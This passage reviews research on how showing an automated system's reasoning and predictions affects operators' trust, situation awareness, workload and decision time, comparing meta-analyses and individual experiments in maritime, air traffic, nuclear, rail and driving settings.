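Researchers have built and tested some of these parts. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) used experimental data to model how a person's trust and workload change as they work with a decision aid. To correct both too little trust and too much, the aid then varied how much information it gave, and how useful that information was, according to the model's estimates. The researchers tested three such policies with people, compared them with an aid that did not adapt, and concluded that varying transparency can optimise the joint performance of person and machine.

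*Smart Transparency* (2025) describes a display for simulated air traffic control that responds to what the operator is doing. An eye tracker records where the operator looks, and software uses between half a second and five seconds of this data to work out whether they are monitoring aircraft, responding to a recommendation or dealing with an anomaly. A longer sample can reveal more about the task, but it delays the display's response.

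To decide what to show, the researchers asked 40 people how they would feel with and without each of 18 items. People would miss detailed trajectory graphs but were indifferent to detailed map features in the trajectory predictions. The researchers then tested the adaptive design against a conventional transparent display with 20 people. They report that the adaptive design improved trust and task performance while keeping the interface easy to use.

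That is encouraging, but the comparison was small and covered performance, workload and trust, not SA. The display's content also depended on what people said they wanted, which can be a poor guide to what helps them. In the second base-defence study, students made their best decisions with the display they rated least usable. An eye tracker that recognises the task also does not detect whether the person has understood the traffic.

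*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of adaptive automation, found that systems that shift tasks between people and machines reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. These findings are only partly relevant here, because changing how much a display shows changes what the operator has to read without handing any tasks to the machine.

### When the software misjudges the moment

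An adaptive display can fail if it wrongly infers the operator's state. A supervisor who has not touched the controls for three minutes may be overloaded, bored or thinking carefully, and each state would need a different display. Situation awareness is especially hard to track during a watch because SAGAT does not work on a live ship.

A more serious problem is that an adaptive display driven by the system's own risk estimate is least helpful when that estimate is too low. In the earlier crossing example, the software missed a collision course because it had a slightly wrong speed for the other ship. If the same software controls how much the operator sees, it may classify the encounter as routine and leave the analysis closed.

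Frequent changes also make a system harder to learn. *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent* describes an artificial helicopter co-pilot that gives more or less help depending on workload, and raises the concern that the crew may struggle to form a stable idea of how it behaves. On a ship, a missing explanation could mean either that nothing is wrong or that the software has classed the supervisor as too busy to read it. Some of the metro drivers already took silence to mean that there was no problem.

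Operators can limit some of this damage if they can overrule the display. Johnson found healthier trust when people could see why a system had adapted and could quickly override it. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which expert controllers set limits on when changes happen and which explanations to show. The resulting interface gives short reasons meant to be easy to read.

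A simpler trigger, the time since the operator last checked a ship, may avoid the need to guess at anyone's state of mind. Zhang and colleagues describe a concept in which one operator supervises up to six ships in quiet waters and spends about ten minutes on each, so that every ship is checked once an hour. Even an alert operator misses whatever happens on a ship during the 50 minutes between checks. The software could show a summary of the risk analysis whenever the gap exceeds a set length, and keep it there until the operator closes it. This would need only a clock, and it would work the same way whether or not the software had detected a danger.

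## What the studies share and why their time results differ

When the screen showed more of a system's analysis, some people in these experiments became slower, some became faster and others did not change. Several researchers who have tried to combine such results mostly agree that transparency adds little workload, but disagree on how much it helps.

### What the reviews found

Bhaskara reviewed the five studies that had varied an autonomous system's transparency as of 2017. Three of them measured how long people took, and only one found that more transparency slowed them down. Participants in that study chose routes for a simulated squad of soldiers. In the second of its two experiments, they spent longer at each checkpoint when the display included the system's reasoning, but adding predictions made no further difference. None of the three studies that measured workload found an effect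 on it. A 2020 journal review by Bhaskara and colleagues, also of five studies, found signs of more accurate decisions, weaker signs of better situation awareness, and a possible increase in workload.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews peer-reviewed experiments published since 2000. A search of three databases returned 1,575 papers, of which 17 compared degrees of transparency in a safety-critical field and measured situation awareness, workload or performance. Nine of the 17 measured situation awareness and found either an improvement or no effect. Workload rose in only two of the 17.

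Results for time were mixed. Where people judged a system's proposals, one study found slower responses, two found faster ones and one found no difference. Only five of the 17 studies measured situation awareness (SA), workload and performance together. In three of these, people responded faster with no loss of SA and no extra workload.

Sargent, Walters and Wickens published a much broader meta-analysis in 2023, which statistically pools the results of many studies. Pharmer and colleagues, who include Wickens, report that it found a large benefit for accuracy, a medium one for speed, and better SA. It also found that people depended more on the automation. Short's *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use and Corresponding Attitudes* (2026) gives some of the effect sizes. An effect size here is the difference between two averages divided by the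 spread of the scores, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

| Effect of more transparency | Overall | Routine work | When the automation failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Transparency reduced errors in both conditions, but less than half as much when the automation failed. Dependence on the automation rose about four times as much when it failed, which is when a supervisor should depend on it least.

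Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, was more sceptical. She accepted only randomised trials in which the situation was uncertain, the display disclosed information about the automation, and the comparison was one she had defined beforehand. That left 46 experiments, 30 of which measured task performance and 12 SA. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she writes that the ten studies she combined in one analysis do not allow the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average. She had not yet combined the results for SA or workload, or checked whether unpublished studies might change the findings.

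### How the conclusions can differ

"We cannot conclude that it helps" is a weaker statement than "it does not help", and Sargent's large average effect does not contradict it. The number of studies matters, and so does how much they disagree. Let k be the number of studies, τ the spread of the true effects from one study to another, and s the sampling error of a single study. If all the studies are the same size, the standard error of the average effect is

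SE = √((τ² + s²)/k)

and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average effect is 0.4, τ is 0.7 and s is 0.3. Ten studies give an interval from −0.07 to 0.87, which includes zero. Eighty-one studies, the number Rajabiyazdi lists for Sargent's meta-analysis, give 0.23 to 0.57, which does not. The same underlying effect would lead one analyst to report a benefit and another to withhold judgement.

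A designer building one new display can't assume it will have the average effect. With these figures, even after 81 studies, 95% of new displays would have effects between about −1.0 and 1.8. Transparency could therefore help on average while many individual displays did harm. TorCHI, the Toronto human–computer interaction group that hosted Rajabiyazdi's talk, summarised her findings similarly, saying that different ways of implementing transparency had led to contradictory results even in similar contexts.

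The analysts also differed in what they pooled. Sargent's group counted raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about an algorithm as transparency. Rajabiyazdi separated displays that added one type of information from those that added two or more. "Performance" can mean accuracy, speed or the number of faults detected, so a combined score can mask a slowdown if accuracy improves.

None of these reviews gives the added time in seconds. A medium effect on speed is two seconds if people's times typically vary by four seconds, and ten seconds if they vary by twenty, so the individual experiments are more useful for estimating the added time.

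### The experiments side by side

The table covers the main experiments that measured SA or time. These include the navigator study (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*) and Selkowitz's 60-participant supply-robot study (*Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*). A dash means there is no separate result for that measure.

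| Experiment | Participants | What the fuller display added | SA | Time | Interval timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van de Merwe and colleagues | 34 navigators | Ship software's reasoning | Higher | Slower | Time to comprehend |
| Madsen and colleagues (2025) | Nautical students and navigators | Layers for each SA level | Uneven across levels | – | – |
| Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) | 131 students | Graphs of the adviser's sums | – | 1.0 s faster | Decision time |
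| Gegoff and colleagues (2023) | 193 people | Factors behind the scores | – | 4.5 s faster | Decision time |
| Gegoff and colleagues (2025) | 142 students | Scores alone, or scores with factors | – | 5.7 s slower, or 1.5 s slower | Decision time |
| Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) | 161 students, two experiments | Graphs of the adviser's sums | – | No difference, then faster | Decision time |
| Mercado and colleagues | Students | Reasoning, predictions, uncertainty | – | No difference | Decision time |
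| Stowers and colleagues | Students | Predictions, uncertainty | – | Slower with uncertainty | Decision time |
| Selkowitz and colleagues | 60 people | Robot's motive, predictions, uncertainty | Levels 2 and 3 higher with predictions | – | – |
| Wright and colleagues, first | 60 people | A short reason | No clear gain | No difference | Decision time |
| Wright and colleagues, second | 60 people | Dangers on both routes and their weights | No gain | About 1.7 s slower, not quite significant | Decision time |
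| Bond and colleagues | 45 people | Longer spoken reports | No difference | – | – |
| Vogl and colleagues | 24 army aviators | Estimate of their own workload | Level 3 higher, level 2 lower | – | – |
| Skraaning and Jamieson, first two | Nuclear crews | Activity of automatic devices | Higher in the second only | Faster | Response to plant upsets |
| Skraaning and Jamieson, third | Nuclear crews | Agent's activity on separate displays | No difference | – | – |
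| Metro experiment | 32 trained railway staff | Reasons and predictions | Level 3 higher, level 1 lower | 0.6 to 0.7 s faster | Braking after a command |
| Wang, He and colleagues | 48 drivers | Boxes around detected objects | Self-rating higher | No direct effect | Takeover time |
| Zou and Borst | 40 non-experts | Steps in a route planner's search | – | Shorter at later levels | Study time |

The nuclear results for SA and time come from van de Merwe and colleagues' review. The crews rated their own SA with SART, and their ratings rose in the second experiment, where spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. The crews also reported lower workload, which can itself raise a SART score, so the SA gain is less certain than the gain in speed.

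Six of the experiments measured both situation awareness (SA) and time, counting the first two nuclear experiments as one. Only the navigators both understood more and took longer. The second convoy group probably took longer without understanding more. The nuclear crews responded faster and, in one experiment, rated their own SA higher.

### Reading time and time saved

Much of the disagreement about time makes sense if a display has two opposite effects:

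added time = reading time − time saved

Reading time is how long a person spends taking in the extra information. Time saved is how long they would otherwise have spent on the thinking it spares them. Suppose a supervisor needs nine seconds to work out whether a turn clears the traffic. A diagram that takes three seconds to read and replaces all of this work makes the supervisor six seconds faster, while a paragraph that takes seven seconds to read and spares only two seconds of work makes them five seconds slower.

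Showing operators the system's risk analysis saves time only if they would otherwise have done that analysis themselves. It adds reading for those who would have approved the turn on trust.

The two-plan experiments fit this account best. With the graphs, students did not have to do the arithmetic themselves, and they usually decided faster. The time saving was largest in Gegoff and colleagues' 2023 experiment, where participants had to do the checking. In their 2025 experiment, students were slowest with the display that showed scores without factors, which gave them something to check but no quick way to check it. That study's abstract reports that more information led to faster decisions, but this was true only when factors were added to the scores, not when the scores themselves were added.

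Practice should reduce the time it takes to read a display more than the time it takes to do the work the display replaces. In the second of the 2025 experiments on choosing a display, the graphs saved no time in the first block but did by the last, which is consistent with this explanation.

The results from the nuclear crews also fit this pattern, since operators don't have to search for the cause when a symbol appears beside a blocked pump. The second convoy experiment fits as well, because the agent's long explanations largely repeated what the map already showed.

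The navigators' slowdown is also understandable, because they had to work out what the software was doing, and showing its reasoning gave them more to understand. The analysis layer saved them some work, such as finding the blocked headings, but navigators without it didn't need to find those headings to report that they understood the planned turn. The same display might have saved time if the task had been to approve or reject the turn.

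Although calculations seem to speed people up and reasons seem to slow them down, reasons can save time when the task is to find a flaw in them. In one study in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, people checked plans for a joint helicopter and drone mission against constraints they had been given. Symbols showing the system's reasoning, predictions and uncertainty improved their SAGAT scores and helped them evaluate the plans faster.

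### Results that do not fit

But the same kind of graphs made no difference to decision time in the first of the 2025 experiments on choosing a display, or in Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft's 2023 experiment with a second task. In the 2025 experiment, students saw the map for six seconds before timing started and may have done part of the work then. The 2023 result is harder to explain, though the second task may have interrupted people's reading.

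In Gegoff and colleagues' 2025 study, participants were slower with the display of all the factors than with no extra information, when they should have been faster. The extra task of judging the display's accuracy may explain this. Zou and Borst's much shorter study times may simply reflect practice.

With the metro and car displays, operators did much of their reading before timing began, so these results provide little evidence for or against the account.

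A more general weakness of this account is that nobody measured reading time and time saved separately. Mercado's students took no longer with a fuller display and Stowers's did, and the account can explain both results by assuming that the time spent reading the display cancelled out the time it saved in Mercado's study but not in Stowers's. The studies' different layouts make this plausible, but it is an explanation after the fact. Eye tracking could measure the reading directly. Of the two studies in van de Merwe's review that recorded how long people's eyes rested on each spot, one found an increase with transparency and the other found none.

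### Other explanations

Experience does not explain why operators became faster in some studies and slower in others. Professionals became slower in the navigator experiment and faster in the nuclear ones, and students' results were also mixed. Experience could still affect how much time a display saves. If a novice needs nine seconds to judge a turn and an expert needs three, a diagram that takes five seconds to read saves the novice four seconds but slows the expert down by two. Twelve of the 17 studies in van de Merwe's review used people without expertise in the task, so they may overstate how much time professionals would save.

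Time limits may also explain why the results differ. The two-plan students had a deadline and the navigators did not, and a deadline cuts off long decisions and discourages careful reading. But speed also differed between Gegoff's displays within the same experiment, and between the two convoy experiments, neither of which had a deadline. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested whether time pressure would weaken the effects of transparency. Tatasciore and Loft have since tested this and concluded in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* that time pressure can affect how people process a highly transparent display. A short limit may therefore make people read less without helping them read more efficiently.

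The most worrying explanation is that people decide faster because they check less, as participants did in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*. People save time both when they skip a check and when the display does a calculation for them, so decision times alone can't show which happened. Sargent's group found that dependence rose when automation failed, which also supports this explanation.

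Accepting advice without checking it probably accounts for some of the faster decisions, but not all of them. The students in the 2024 two-plan experiment decided faster without accepting more wrong advice, and the time saving was largest in the 2023 experiment, which required participants to check. It also doesn't explain the navigators' result, because they had no advice to accept or reject.

The kind of time measured is harder to rule out as a reason for the differing results. The navigator experiment timed comprehension, while most of the others timed decisions or responses. Its task, participants and display also differed from theirs, so comparing the studies can't isolate the effect of what was timed. Timing both comprehension and decisions in the same navigators would help test this explanation.

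### Five seconds at sea and on the road

If an analysis takes eight seconds to read and saves three, it adds five seconds overall. That is 0.4% of the 21.6 minutes the ships take to reach their closest point in the earlier crossing example, but 71% of the seven seconds a driver might have to take over control of a car.

The 71% figure understates the driver's problem, because the driver spends the first eight seconds reading and the car reaches the danger before the driver has finished. Even a display that saved time overall would have this problem if it took eight seconds to read. For a driver, the explanation has to be very short or arrive before the emergency. At sea, the deadline is the last safe moment to turn, which comes before the closest point of approach, but a supervisor who starts early still has minutes to spare.

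That margin shrinks when one person supervises many vessels. Suppose that requests for a decision arrive at random, on average every 30 seconds, and that the supervisor deals with them one at a time. If the average decision takes s seconds and the average gap between requests is a seconds, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from request to decision as

T = s/(1 − s/a)

This assumes that decision times vary widely, with many short ones and a few long ones. T is 60 seconds at 20 seconds per decision and 150 seconds at 25. The five extra seconds of reading add 90 seconds to T because each request also waits for the ones ahead of it. If requests came only every five minutes, the same five seconds would raise T from about 21 to 27 seconds.

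A display can also reduce the number of vessels that operators need to examine closely. When airline pilots in Sadler's study saw each landing's probability of success, they searched for alternatives for about one fewer aircraft out of every six. If reading the analysis takes five seconds for each of six aircraft and a search takes 30 seconds, avoiding one search saves as much time as the reading adds.
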